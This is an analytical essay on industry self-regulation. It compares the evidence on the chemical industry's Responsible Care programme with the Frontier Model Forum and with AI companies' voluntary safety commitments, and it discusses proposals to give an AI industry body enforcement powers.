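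Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to solve this problem with instrumental variables. They looked for something that makes a firm more likely to join but has no other effect on the plant being studied, then used the resulting differences in membership to estimate the programme's effect. In their example, Dow Chemical comes under pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care now costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. When Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member's plant too, even though nobody has put any pressure on that plant. If plants like the one in Louisiana go on to pollute less than comparable plants elsewhere, the programme is probably the reason.

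Firms with a single plant have no other plants to use in this way, so the researchers relied on other facts, such as whether the firm had belonged to the association before the programme began and how common membership was in its line of business.

The Dow example depends on the pressure in New Jersey not affecting Louisiana in any other way. It would fail if Dow's engineers developed a cleaner process for the first plant and then installed it at the second. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger admit that they have to assume this did not happen. Their statistical checks did not contradict the assumption, but cannot prove it. If the assumption were wrong in this example, Responsible Care would look better than it was, so the error could not explain an unfavourable result.

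Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. In the version of the study published in 2013, they estimate that Responsible Care membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants owned by non-members. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase is equivalent to losing roughly four years of progress.

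The exact number deserves little weight because the researchers' earlier working paper gave different figures. Its main estimate, from a smaller sample of 2,735 plants, was indistinguishable from zero, with a plausible range from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. Some of its other models gave increases of 7 to 9%. The estimated size of the harm therefore depends on the sample and the model, but neither version contains evidence that the programme led the average member to pollute less.

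In the working paper, air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year at members' plants between 1990 and 2000, and by 2.6% at other plants. The members' advantage disappears once Gamper-Rabindran and Finger allow for a plant's earlier pollution, its size, its line of business and its owner's reasons for joining. Members started out dirtier, and King and Lenox found that dirty firms tended to improve faster the following year whether or not they were members.

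The programme's unfavourable effect was larger at cleaner plants, while some of the dirtiest ones may have cut their pollution a little. This would be expected if peer pressure falls mainly on laggards, or if laggards learn the most from others. However, the working paper finds a statistically significant reduction in pollution at only about 1% of members' plants.

### Accidents seem to have fallen

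In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, the same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a very different result for accidents. Across 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001, they counted 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Firms must report accidents this serious to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety agency.

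Members' plants had 1.59 of these accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 at other plants. But members tended to run larger and more hazardous plants, so the researchers again needed an instrument. They used the share of a firm's toxic emissions classed as "hazardous air pollutants", which federal law required firms to control with the best available technology. A firm with a high share had to make expensive emissions cuts anyway, so the programme's pollution code added little to its costs, which made it more likely to join.

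The table shows their estimates for members' plants, in accidents per 100 plants a year.

| Type of accident | Without the programme | With the programme | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All serious accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 | 2.99 (69%) |
| Accidents involving chemical processes or breaches of rules related to the codes | 6.70 | 0.95 | 5.75 (86%) |
| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 (not significant) |

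These estimated reductions are probably too large. The accidents in the second row are a subset of those in the first, so their rate cannot be higher, yet the model's estimate without the programme is 6.70 for the subset and 4.31 for all accidents. The first two reductions are also significant only at the lenient 10% level. Members' plants had about 126 serious accidents over the whole period, while the estimate in the first row implies that the programme prevented about 237 more.

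The instrument is also open to question. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that equipment for burning or absorbing fumes has little to do with preventing falls or explosions, and that separate agencies regulate pollution and workplace safety. Their argument is plausible, but a firm that has to install new pollution controls might inspect its old pipes at the same time. The estimated effect of Responsible Care would then include safety improvements that the pollution law had caused.

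The researchers also tried a simpler method, matching each member's plant with non-members' plants that had a similar chance of belonging. In the published version of the study, this gives a much more believable reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year, or about 50 accidents over the period. Matching adjusts only for observed differences, so it could understate the benefit if members were riskier in ways the data do not capture. The programme probably prevented some accidents, but the number is quite uncertain. Li, Khanna and Vidovic's *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* found no statistically significant further effect when the association later made outside certification compulsory.

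### What peer pressure and learning could achieve

The accident result suggests that informal pressure can work under some conditions. Chief executives met quarterly in regional groups, where leading firms pressed the laggards to follow the codes. A chief executive who had to sign the annual report and then face these colleagues had a reason to ask about safety at his plants. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think the programme worked mainly by drawing senior managers' attention to safety and requiring plants to audit their own safety, which could reveal mistakes.

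Attention may be enough to prevent many accidents. A manager can order workers to check pressure gauges or keep flammable liquids away from sparks, and the workers have good reason to cooperate because they are at risk. The firm also saves money on insurance and liability. But cutting toxic emissions often requires redesigning a process or buying new equipment, and the savings may be small, especially for pollutants that the law does not restrict. A chief executive might therefore yield to pressure from his peers on safety but resist it on pollution, even though the code covered both.

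Learning has similar limits. The association held many workshops, and each code contained practical advice on organising environmental work, but information is useful only to a firm that can act on it. King and Lenox cite a study of 16 facilities by Nash and Howard in which Responsible Care most influenced firms that already had some environmental programme. Information also flowed more easily among these firms. The small companies that most worried the large ones may therefore have been the least able to benefit.

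This explanation of the two results is plausible but untested. The researchers did not measure how much pressure executives felt at the meetings, or compare firms that attended often with firms that rarely did. Accidents might also have fallen because members prepared earlier than other firms for the federal accident-prevention rules of the 1990s.

### A better reputation without cleaner plants

The pollution studies seem hard to reconcile with the share-price evidence that accidents at member firms did less harm to other firms once the programme existed. A comparison from King and Lenox helps explain how both could be true. Fishermen who share a fishery have to protect the fish, because publicity won't help them if the stock collapses. Chemical firms wanted to protect their reputation, and pollution hurt them only as far as it damaged that reputation. Their association could therefore help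 them by changing what people believed about the industry, even if emissions stayed the same.

This need not involve deception. Barnett and King cite psychological research on why some accidents alarm people more than others. A train crash can kill many people without causing much wider fear, because people feel they understand trains. A small leak at a nuclear waste store may cause far more fear, because people take it as a warning of something worse. When a chemical company explains its plant to the neighbours, they feel they understand it a little better, so the next leak should alarm them less, even if the plant leaks as often as before.

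If the accident study is right, the gap between reputation and performance was narrower for safety than for pollution. That would make sense, because firms that join together to protect a reputation tend to work on the failures outsiders notice. An explosion makes the news, while a slow release of solvent usually doesn't, even when the figures are in a public register. But investors do not seem to have given members much credit for being safer, since members lost as much as other firms when someone else had an accident.

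### The nuclear operators had a regulator behind them

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear operators set up after Three Mile Island. Barnett and King quote INPO's founding chairman as saying that each licensed operator was a "hostage" of every other. Chemical executives said something similar after Bhopal. But the political scientist Joseph Rees, whose research King and Lenox rely on, judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents.

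Unlike the chemical association, INPO could tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, about an operator that would not improve. It had done so twice by the time King and Lenox wrote. Each time the commission could then carry out its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO could usually rely on persuasion because operators knew what might happen if persuasion failed. This arrangement also reduces the antitrust problem, since a public authority, rather than a group of competitors, imposes the penalty.

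The comparison doesn't prove that the regulator made the difference. The nuclear industry had far fewer companies, so each could watch the others more easily. Regulation also limited competition between them, so an operator that spent more on safety had less reason to fear losing business to a cheaper rival. INPO's success is also harder to measure because, as Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note, almost all the firms in a concentrated industry tend to join such a programme at the same time, leaving researchers no outsiders for comparison. The favourable verdict on INPO comes from a detailed case study, while the unfavourable one on Responsible Care's pollution record is based on data from thousands of plants.

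King and Lenox hypothesize that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders". The penalties have to come from outsiders so that firms cannot use them against their rivals, and those outsiders have to know enough to tell a good plant from a bad one. A government regulator is the obvious candidate, but King and Lenox also suggest independent certifiers, or journalists and campaigners with access to good data. By 1998, chemical executives were losing faith in the gentle approach, and the association was moving towards third-party verification.

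## Responsible Care after 2005: compulsory outside certification

Some accounts of Responsible Care date compulsory certification to 2002 and others to 2005, depending on whether they mean when it was approved or when it took effect. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that the ACC approved it in June 2002, launched the process in 2004 and required it of members from 2005. Each company had until the end of 2007 to complete its first round of audits. A management system replaced the old codes earlier, during 2002, according to an email from Terry Yosie, an ACC vice-president, quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

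Yosie also said that the association was taking Lenox's research and other criticism seriously. Phillips, who managed Responsible Care at the ACC, gave further reasons in 2006. In 1988, 87% of the programme's requirements went beyond the law. By 2002 the law required more, and the figure had fallen to 25%. Performance had levelled off in some areas, and the programme had so little support among outsiders that some called for independent oversight.

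A milder form of checking already existed. From 1996, members could invite people from other chemical companies to review their management systems, and more than 60% did. But these reviewers did not look for breaches of regulations or measure a plant's emissions.

The members argued hard over certification. By Phillips's account, opponents said that it would cost too much during a downturn, that nobody wanted another audit, and that it would turn an ethical commitment into paperwork. Some also argued that management systems had not been shown to improve performance anywhere. A majority expected certification to improve performance, and researchers later tested that expectation.

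### What the auditors examine

Auditors certify a company's management system, meaning the policies, procedures and records it uses to find hazards, set targets and correct mistakes. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Management System Technical Specification* (2019) requires a company to rank its risks, set goals with deadlines, train its workers and look for the root causes of significant accidents. But the company decides what to measure and which criteria to judge itself by, and the specification sets no limit on emissions or accidents.

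A plant that releases 50 tonnes of a solvent a year could pass its audit without reducing that amount, provided it set a target of 48 tonnes, assigned someone to the task, measured the result and investigated why it missed the target. A plant that releases only five tonnes could fail if it keeps no record of how it ranks its risks.

According to the American Chemistry Council's *Illustrating Progress & Performance*, auditors read documents, observe the workplace and interview employees, so they should notice if workers ignore a written procedure. Auditors may also ask about results. An executive at Momentive, a chemical company, told Adhesives Mag that its plants had to share figures on emissions and permit compliance and show how they were improving. Such figures help an auditor judge whether the system works, but there is no common level that companies must reach to pass.

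A company can choose between the ACC's own standard and RC14001, which combines Responsible Care with ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management systems. Some customers already demanded ISO 14001, and the combined version saved their suppliers a second audit. Under either standard, members must now also implement three codes, on security, product safety and process safety.

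### Which plants, how often, and who pays

The auditors visit a company's headquarters and a sample of its plants. Momentive's audit, for example, covered its headquarters and six plants. The audit firm SAI Global (2018) explains in *Sector Specific Scheme Requirements*, a document for clients, that the ACC sets a minimum sample of US sites for each three-year cycle. A company that completes the sample has met its obligation for that cycle, although the ACC does not recognise the unvisited plants as certified. Sampling works less well if headquarters does not control what happens at every plant.

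A company must renew its certification every three years. The ACC's standard lets it choose either a certificate that lasts three years and requires at least one follow-up audit a year, or a statement that its system conformed on the day of issue, with no follow-up until the next cycle. A company that takes the second option could neglect its system for much of the three years and restore it before the auditors return. SAI Global plans all its audits with the client in advance, so its visits are not a surprise.

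The company also selects the audit firm from an approved list, negotiates the contract and pays the fees. This creates a conflict of interest, because a strict auditor may lose clients to a more lenient competitor. By 2006, ACC members could choose from more than a dozen approved firms.

As safeguards, the national accreditation body, ANAB, monitors the audit firms, and a technical board oversees the whole process, including the approval of auditors. However, SRI Quality System Registrar's *Responsible Care* notes that the ACC assembled this board. The auditors are therefore formally independent of each company, but the association whose members they examine still has a good deal of influence over the rules. Whether this has made the audits lenient is unknown, because the studies of certification measured emissions, accidents and inspections rather than the auditors' decisions.

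### What outsiders learn, and what follows a failure

Certification came with more disclosure. Members must report performance data to the ACC every year, and by 2006 the association was posting figures on its website for individual companies as well as for the industry. Researchers could also look up which companies were certified. But the ACC's 2019 list of members' obligations does not include publishing audit reports, so outsiders might learn only that a company had passed, as with the chemical distributors' audits.

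A company normally gets a chance to fix faults in its system. SAI Global issues a certificate only after the client has resolved any failures to meet the standard. Companies must also pass their audits on schedule. The American Chemistry Council states that those that do not are "subject to ACC's Governance process", but it does not name a penalty there.

The American Chemistry Council (ACC)'s description of the audits, the 2019 specification and the ACC's *Management System Certification* page all omit the number of members suspended or expelled since 2005. The number could be zero, or the ACC could be handling cases privately. Academic papers written after 2005 repeat that the association has never expelled a member for non-compliance, but the source they cite dates from 2000, so it can't cover the certification era.

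Membership lists might help, but the ACC has not always shared them. It refused to give Li and colleagues the lists they needed for 2002 to 2004, despite repeated calls and emails. Even complete lists would not settle the matter, because a company that expects to fail can resign before it is expelled. Certification is unlikely to explain most of the fall in membership from about 180 firms in the late 1990s to a little over 120 in 2006, since the Duke Chronicle put membership at about 100 in 2002, before any audits were compulsory.

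### Emissions did not fall faster

If certification made members take the programme more seriously, their emissions should have fallen faster than other firms' after 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) tested this with a difference-in-differences comparison of 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, using instrumental variables to account for firms' reasons for joining. Across several models, certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions on average.

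An earlier draft with almost the same title (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) shows how easily a simpler comparison could mislead. It covers 935 plants, so its figures differ from the published ones. Average air emissions fell from about 190,000 pounds a year before 2005 to 120,000 afterwards at members' plants, and from 98,000 to 80,000 at other plants. Members had closed much of the gap, which makes certification look successful.

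But a few very large plants can dominate an average in pounds, so the researchers also used logarithms, which measure proportional changes and give each plant equal weight. By this measure, emissions fell by about 46% at members' plants and about 50% at the others, and the difference was not significant. When the researchers control for other influences in the draft, the estimated effect of certification is a 5% increase in emissions, with a plausible range from a 12% reduction to a 26% increase, so a modest benefit was still possible.

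The effect may also have varied over time. In the same draft, the estimates for members' plants shift to reductions of about 10% in 2009 and 12% in 2010. Certification may have taken a few years to work, since a company has to find its problems before it can fix them. But these were also years of recession and weak recovery. If demand fell more for members' products than for other firms', members' emissions would have fallen more even if certification had no effect. The published study also examined how the effect varied, and its average result is compatible with certification having helped at some plants and done nothing, or even harm, at others.

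In a 2014 draft on accidents, Li and colleagues state the opposite, that certification reduced emissions. But they rely on an early version of the emissions study, and that result did not hold in later versions.

Two features of the research could make certification look less effective than it was:

- The draft counts every member's plant as certified from 2005, but by 2006 auditors had certified only about 100 plants, and the ACC expected about 300 by the end of 2007. Many of the "certified" plants had not yet had an audit, and some would never have one.
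- Members knew from 2002 that the audits were coming. A company that cleaned up in 2003 to prepare for its audit would have lowered its emissions in the "before" period, which makes the later improvement look smaller.

Research on ISO 14001 is a reason not to dismiss management-system audits altogether. Vidovic and colleagues' draft cites two careful studies, one by Potoski and Prakash and one by Toffel, in which certified plants cut their emissions more than uncertified ones. A third, by King and others, found that certification gave outsiders information about a firm's efforts but was not associated with lower emissions.

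The first two results may not carry over to Responsible Care. Plants that volunteer for ISO 14001 may already have managers who want to use it, while the ACC required all its members to be certified, including those that only wanted to pass.

### Too few accidents to tell

Li and colleagues found no statistically significant average effect of certification on the probability or severity of accidents, even after they accounted for firms' reasons for joining. They used 10,315 yearly observations of 1,136 plants, owned by 566 firms, between 1996 and 2010. But serious accidents are so rare that the result is much less informative than a sample this large would usually be.

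The 2014 draft uses a larger sample of 1,460 plants, 445 of them belonging to members. It counts only 150 serious accidents in 16 years, using the same definition as Finger and Gamper-Rabindran.

| Plants | Accidents, 1995 to 2004 | Per year | Accidents, 2005 to 2010 | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 32 | 3.2 | 23 | 3.8 |
| Non-members | 59 | 5.9 | 36 | 6.0 |

Members' plants had 3.2 accidents a year before certification became compulsory. At that rate, they would have about 19 over the next six years. If certification prevented a quarter of them, there would be 14 or 15, a reduction most safety managers would be very pleased with. But chance alone typically moves a count of 19 up or down by about four, so a researcher could easily miss a real benefit or find one that does not exist.

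The formal estimate is just as uncertain. In a 2017 appendix, Li and colleagues estimate the effect of certification in the larger sample at 0.09 percentage points more accidents per plant per year, with a standard error of 0.28 points. The plausible range runs from 0.46 points fewer to 0.64 points more. In an average year, 0.81% of members' plants had an accident, so certification could have done anything from preventing more than half of these accidents to increasing them by about three quarters.

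Certification probably did not eliminate most serious accidents at members' plants, since the count did not fall. But the study's finding of "no significant effect" does not prove that the audits achieved nothing.

Results for single years show how much chance matters. Members' plants had no accidents in 2009, and the draft's main model estimates a statistically significant reduction for that year. But they also had none in 2004, the year before certification became compulsory, and they had five in 2010.

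The appendix also contains some weak evidence in favour of certification. Li and colleagues used a method from earlier research on Responsible Care to compare members with non-members before and after 2005. In the first period, members were somewhat more likely to have accidents, but the difference was not significant. In the second, they were less likely to have accidents, and the difference was significant at the lenient 10% level. Most of the estimated effects on injuries and hospitalisations in their main models also point towards a benefit, but they are not significant. These results justify little more than keeping the question open.

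Li and colleagues suggest in their draft that members may already have done what the auditors would ask for, because safety is in a firm's own interest. This is plausible, especially if the programme had reduced accidents in its early years, but a benefit too small to detect in the data would produce the same result.

These results are weak evidence about disasters on the scale of Bhopal. The study measures harm to employees, so it would miss a leak that injured only the neighbours. Cutting the annual risk of a catastrophe from one in a thousand to one in two thousand would be extremely valuable, but six years of data could not reveal the change. Researchers might learn more from smaller and more frequent events, such as minor leaks and failed safety valves, if plants recorded them consistently.

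### Fewer planned inspections

Membership seems to have affected how the government treated companies. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found strong evidence that the federal workplace safety agency made fewer planned inspections of Responsible Care participants than of other firms, and some sign that the inspections were more lenient.

They concentrated on planned inspections because other visits can follow an accident or a complaint, and members might have had fewer of those simply because less had gone wrong. A planned inspection does not depend on a plant's performance at the time, so a difference there is better evidence that the agency treated members more favourably. The reduction in planned inspections was not large enough to lower a member's overall chance of having any inspection.

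This arrangement would be sensible if certification made plants safer. An agency has a limited number of inspectors, so it makes sense to send them to plants that a competent auditor hasn't already examined. But without good evidence that the audits reduce accidents, the public may be giving up a check by a government inspector, who can impose a penalty, for a check by a firm that the company chose and paid. Planned inspections are also the most likely to find a hazard before anybody gets hurt or complains.

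How much safety members' workers lost depends on how well the inspections prevented accidents. In the 2014 draft, each inspection of a plant was associated with a 0.63-percentage-point lower probability of an accident two to five years later, a drop nearly as large as the average probability of 0.69%. That estimate is probably too high. A serious accident leads to an inspection, and with only 150 accidents across 1,460 plants, few plants would have had a second one soon afterwards whatever the inspectors did. The draft also finds fewer accidents in the year after larger fines, but that finding is open to the same objection.

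Li and Khanna's result concerns participation in Responsible Care, so it does not show that inspectors relied on the audits. Inspectors might have trusted the association's name, or members might have dealt with officials more skilfully. Whatever the reason, if a company can get lighter inspection by joining, without becoming safer, the benefit adds to the risk of adverse selection.

### The claim that members are three times safer

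The ACC presents the programme as a success. The trade publication 3E interviewed the ACC's chief executive, Chris Jahn, and a senior DuPont executive, and credited Responsible Care with making members three times safer than chemical companies outside the association and four times safer than manufacturers in general. Jahn called 2023 the members' safest year yet, with no deaths among employees or contractors. Their rate of recordable injuries, normally expressed as cases per 100 full-time workers a year, fell from 0.74 to 0.64. The most serious process safety events, accidents such as leaks and fires, were 19% below their 2017 level but up 0.5% since 2022.

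The article does not explain the calculation behind the threefold difference, and the American Chemistry Council's *Driving Safety & Sustainability for the Chemical Industry*, its current overview of the programme, does not repeat the figure. The figure could still be correct, because it may measure something different from the 2014 draft, with which it seems to conflict. In the draft, members' plants had serious accidents slightly more often than other plants (0.81% a year against 0.64%, not a significant difference). But the draft counts accidents per plant, while an injury rate usually allows for the number of workers. If a typical member's plant had 600 workers and a typical non-member's had 200, the member's plant would have less than half as many serious accidents per worker. Most recordable injuries are also much less serious than the accidents in the draft, and a company can be good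 at preventing cuts and falls without being good at preventing explosions.

Even a correct figure would not show that Responsible Care caused the difference, because members were different kinds of companies to begin with. In the 2014 draft, 86% of the observations of members' plants involve publicly traded companies, compared with 30% for other plants. Members' parent companies owned an average of 19 plants, while those of other plants owned between five and six. A large company can afford full-time safety specialists and newer equipment whether or not it belongs to an association. It may also make different products. A highly automated plant that produces one basic chemical in bulk exposes fewer people to everyday injuries than a small plant where workers mix and pack paint by hand.

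Suppose that before certification members had 0.7 injuries per 100 workers and other firms had 2.1, and that neither rate had changed ten years later. The association could truthfully say that members were three times safer, but certification would have changed nothing. The recent fall in members' injuries is also weak evidence that certification works without figures for comparable firms outside the programme.

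Jahn also told 3E that when there is an incident at a chemical company, "whether they're a member or not, that gives us a black eye". After nearly two decades of compulsory audits, the head of the association still thought that other firms' accidents damaged members' reputations. This is one executive's opinion, and he was using it to explain why members keep improving, but it suggests that the public still does not distinguish certified companies from uncertified ones.

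## The Frontier Model Forum: an AI industry body without power to punish

In July 2023, seven AI companies voluntarily promised the White House that they would test their models for dangerous abilities before release, guard them against theft, share information about risks, and set up or join a forum for developing common safety standards. Five days later, four of the seven (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) launched the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Meta, also among the seven, joined in May 2024. Unlike chemical firms, which wrote their code after a disaster, AI developers created their industry body before their industry had suffered one.

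According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, the organisation identifies good safety practice, supports research, and helps companies, governments and academics share information. It focuses on the most severe risks, such as models that could help someone make a biological weapon or attack computer networks. Member firms fund it through fees and fill its board. Unlike most trade associations, it does not lobby.

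The Forum is small. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. The 2025 figure is $500,000 per member, which is trivial for companies of this size. A research fund of about $12 million, partly funded by philanthropists, has produced tests that developers can use, including one with 322 questions that measures whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus research.

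### What a member has to do

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* lists the conditions for joining. A company must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale. It must acknowledge publicly that such models pose risks, and publish its guidelines for managing them. It must also support outside evaluations and research, take part in the Forum's work, and help fund it for at least three years.

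Under the most demanding condition, a company has to provide evidence that it assesses its models and that its safety reviews "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment". Because of the word "may", a company whose reviewers can recommend a delay would seem to qualify even if its executives had overruled them every time.

These are conditions for admission. The Forum's public documents on its mission, membership and information sharing don't provide for audits of existing members, by the Forum or anyone else, and don't mention fines, suspensions or expulsions. The Forum's bylaws may let the board remove a member, as those of many associations do, but no member has left so far. Chris Meserole, the executive director, named the same six companies as members in his June 2026 testimony to a congressional subcommittee, *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026). On paper, the Forum is therefore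 even more lenient than the chemical association of the 1990s, which had a stated policy of expelling persistent offenders but never used it.

Informal pressure could partly make up for the Forum's lack of power to punish. In Responsible Care, chief executives met their peers every quarter and had to sign their firms' reports. The Forum's board is made up mostly of policy or public affairs executives. They can embarrass one another, but people in such jobs rarely make the final decision on when to release a model. The AI companies' chief executives may well talk to each other elsewhere, though outsiders would not know what they had agreed.

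### Advice and yardsticks

The Forum mostly produces advice. By the end of July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* listed 18 issue briefs and five longer technical reports, on subjects such as how to test a model for dangerous biological knowledge and how to set the capability level at which a developer should add safeguards. One of the technical reports gives guidance on third-party assessments, but it does not oblige anyone to have one.

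Some of the Forum's work would be useful to a stricter body. The Forum has released a method for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to give help that its safeguards should block. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes how assessors score how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's capability, how broad that capability is, and how easy the jailbreak is to use and to discover. The Forum plans to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings. An auditor could not fairly pass or fail a company on ratings that vary with the assessor, so someone has to do this work before enforcement is possible.

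### Warnings that only members receive

The Forum's most distinctive achievement is an information-sharing agreement that all its members signed in March 2025. Its announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, lists three kinds of information: flaws in models or their safeguards, attempts to steal or manipulate models, and new capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. If a researcher at Google found a prompt that made several companies' models explain how to break into the controls of a water utility, Google could warn the other five members, and they could block the prompt before criminals learned of it.

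The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members had used their information-sharing agreement to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It gives no figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether members share most of what they find or only what is convenient. The agreement is voluntary and its full text is not public. A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, an online discussion, complained that he could not find out whether or how the Forum would enforce it.

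Sharing with governments also depends on goodwill. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes developers briefing an agency on a new capability or early findings from their own tests, on terms that suit both sides. By contrast, the nuclear operators' institute could report a stubborn member to the regulator. The Forum's agreement covers three categories of information, including threats and dangerous capabilities, but none covers a member's failure to keep its own safety promises.

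Because only members receive the warnings, outsiders have some reason to join. This was apparently not enough for Elon Musk's company xAI, which Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, calls the only major frontier lab outside the Forum. Thomas must not be counting Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, and smaller Western companies such as Mistral and Cohere are not members either. The Forum's membership list does not show whether xAI declined to join or would have failed the safety conditions.

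The Forum now plans to try sharing information with frontier developers that are not members. This is clearly a good idea for public safety, because dangerous techniques can also cause harm when used on non-members' models. But it would also encourage free riding, because outsiders would get one of the few benefits that members receive for their fees.

### What happened to earlier promises

The voluntary commitments to the White House, which 16 AI companies made between 2023 and 2024, are a useful test of what companies do when nobody can penalise them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025) scored each company on how far its public disclosures showed that it was keeping its commitments. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was just over half. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, the numbers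 that a thief would need to copy a model. The average for that commitment was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have protected its models, because the researchers could score only public information and companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail. But outsiders cannot tell a careful company from a careless one when both stay silent, which is how a reputation commons arises. The scores also describe an earlier period. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. The institute, a campaign group that grades AI companies, still thought that these frameworks "have weak teeth", because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds,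 truly independent audits and clear rules about who decides.

Companies faced no penalty for scoring low on the 2023 promises. They could also weaken their practices without breaking any specific promise. Thomas writes that OpenAI responded to competition by spending less time on pre-release safety testing.

Anthropic's case is more revealing because the company openly withdrew a specific promise and explained why. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause developing more powerful models if its safeguards were not adequate for them. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

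Thomas quotes Anthropic's explanation that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This argument has some merit. If one developer stops and the others carry on, companies that may be less careful will build the same dangerous capabilities a few months later. The developer that stopped also loses customers and investors, and therefore some of its influence over how the industry behaves. So if one firm out of six paused, it could harm itself badly without protecting the public much.

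The Future of Life Institute was not persuaded and urged Anthropic to reverse course on version 3.0, although it praised the company's framework as comparatively detailed and noted its commitment to third-party audits. An obvious objection is that Anthropic already had rivals when it made the pledge, and a promise to pause is meant to bind the company when pausing would hurt its business. A developer with a comfortable lead can wait for its safeguards without falling behind, so a promise that applies mainly in that situation adds little to what the developer might have done anyway. Outsiders also have to trust the company's own judgment of how far ahead it is.

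Both sides' arguments fit what Gunningham called an assurance problem. Anthropic was not confident that its rivals would hold back too, and the Forum had no means of reassuring it. The change had no visible effect on Anthropic's standing in the Forum. The company was still a member in June, and it could presumably still meet the condition on safety reviews, which requires only that the reviews may delay a model's deployment.

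Thomas concludes that the competitive structure left Anthropic "no choice". That is too generous, since the company could have kept the pledge and accepted the competitive disadvantage, or kept a narrower version of it. But he seems right about the broader point that a firm is under constant pressure to give up a safety promise if its competitors can ignore it without consequence.

In November 2026, ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" with Canada and five other countries. They agreed to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. Google and Meta had not signed when BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* appeared, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

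### Two ways to give an industry body power

Thomas, a law student at Harvard, wants Congress to turn the Forum into a self-regulatory organisation that a government agency supervises. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) proposes that developers insure each other against catastrophe through a single specialised company, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers). Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, but says it did not fund the research.

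| | Supervised self-regulation | Mutual insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the rules? | The industry body, subject to the agency's approval | The insurer, through the terms of its policies |
| Who punishes? | The industry body, with fines, suspension of a model or a ban; the agency could also act | The insurer, by raising premiums, refusing cover or refusing to pay a claim |
| What stops a developer from leaving? | A law that makes membership compulsory | A law that makes insurance compulsory, with one specialised insurer in the market |

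Both proposals therefore rely on a law in the last row. An industry can write its own rules and choose its own penalties, but it cannot easily stop a member from leaving.

### A body modelled on the brokers' regulator

Thomas's model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American securities brokers. A brokerage firm must belong to FINRA to trade. FINRA writes rules on matters such as customer protection and record-keeping, inspects its members, and can fine them or permanently ban them from the business. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves the rules and hears appeals, and a member can then go to court.

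For AI, Congress would create a new supervising agency and require every developer above a certain size to join the Forum. The size test might use computing power, revenue or research spending. Each member would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency. Members' fees would pay for staff at market salaries, which a government department could not match. Safety researchers on loan from the companies could help write the rules for audits.

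Thomas gives the example of a new model that scores above a set level on a biological risk test. The developer would have to complete a list of further tests before release and, if the results were inadequate, improve its safeguards or withhold the model. If it released the model anyway, the Forum could suspend the model and impose a fine with the force of federal law. The agency could go to court if the Forum failed to act.

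The arrangement is also meant to keep pace with the technology. Minor changes, such as an update to a test, could take effect at once, and the agency would have a period (60 days in FINRA's case) to reverse them. Major rules would need approval after public comment, which in finance often takes a few months.

Government supervision would also deal with the antitrust problem that limited the chemical association, since Congress has given FINRA's members a legal basis for coordinating their standards. A developer that wanted to spend more time on testing would know that its American rivals had to do the same.

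Foreign rivals would be harder to hold to the standard. A US law could restrict sales of a Chinese model in the United States, but it could not readily stop a Chinese company from developing one. American members might then resist a strict rule for much the same reason Anthropic gave for dropping its pledge.

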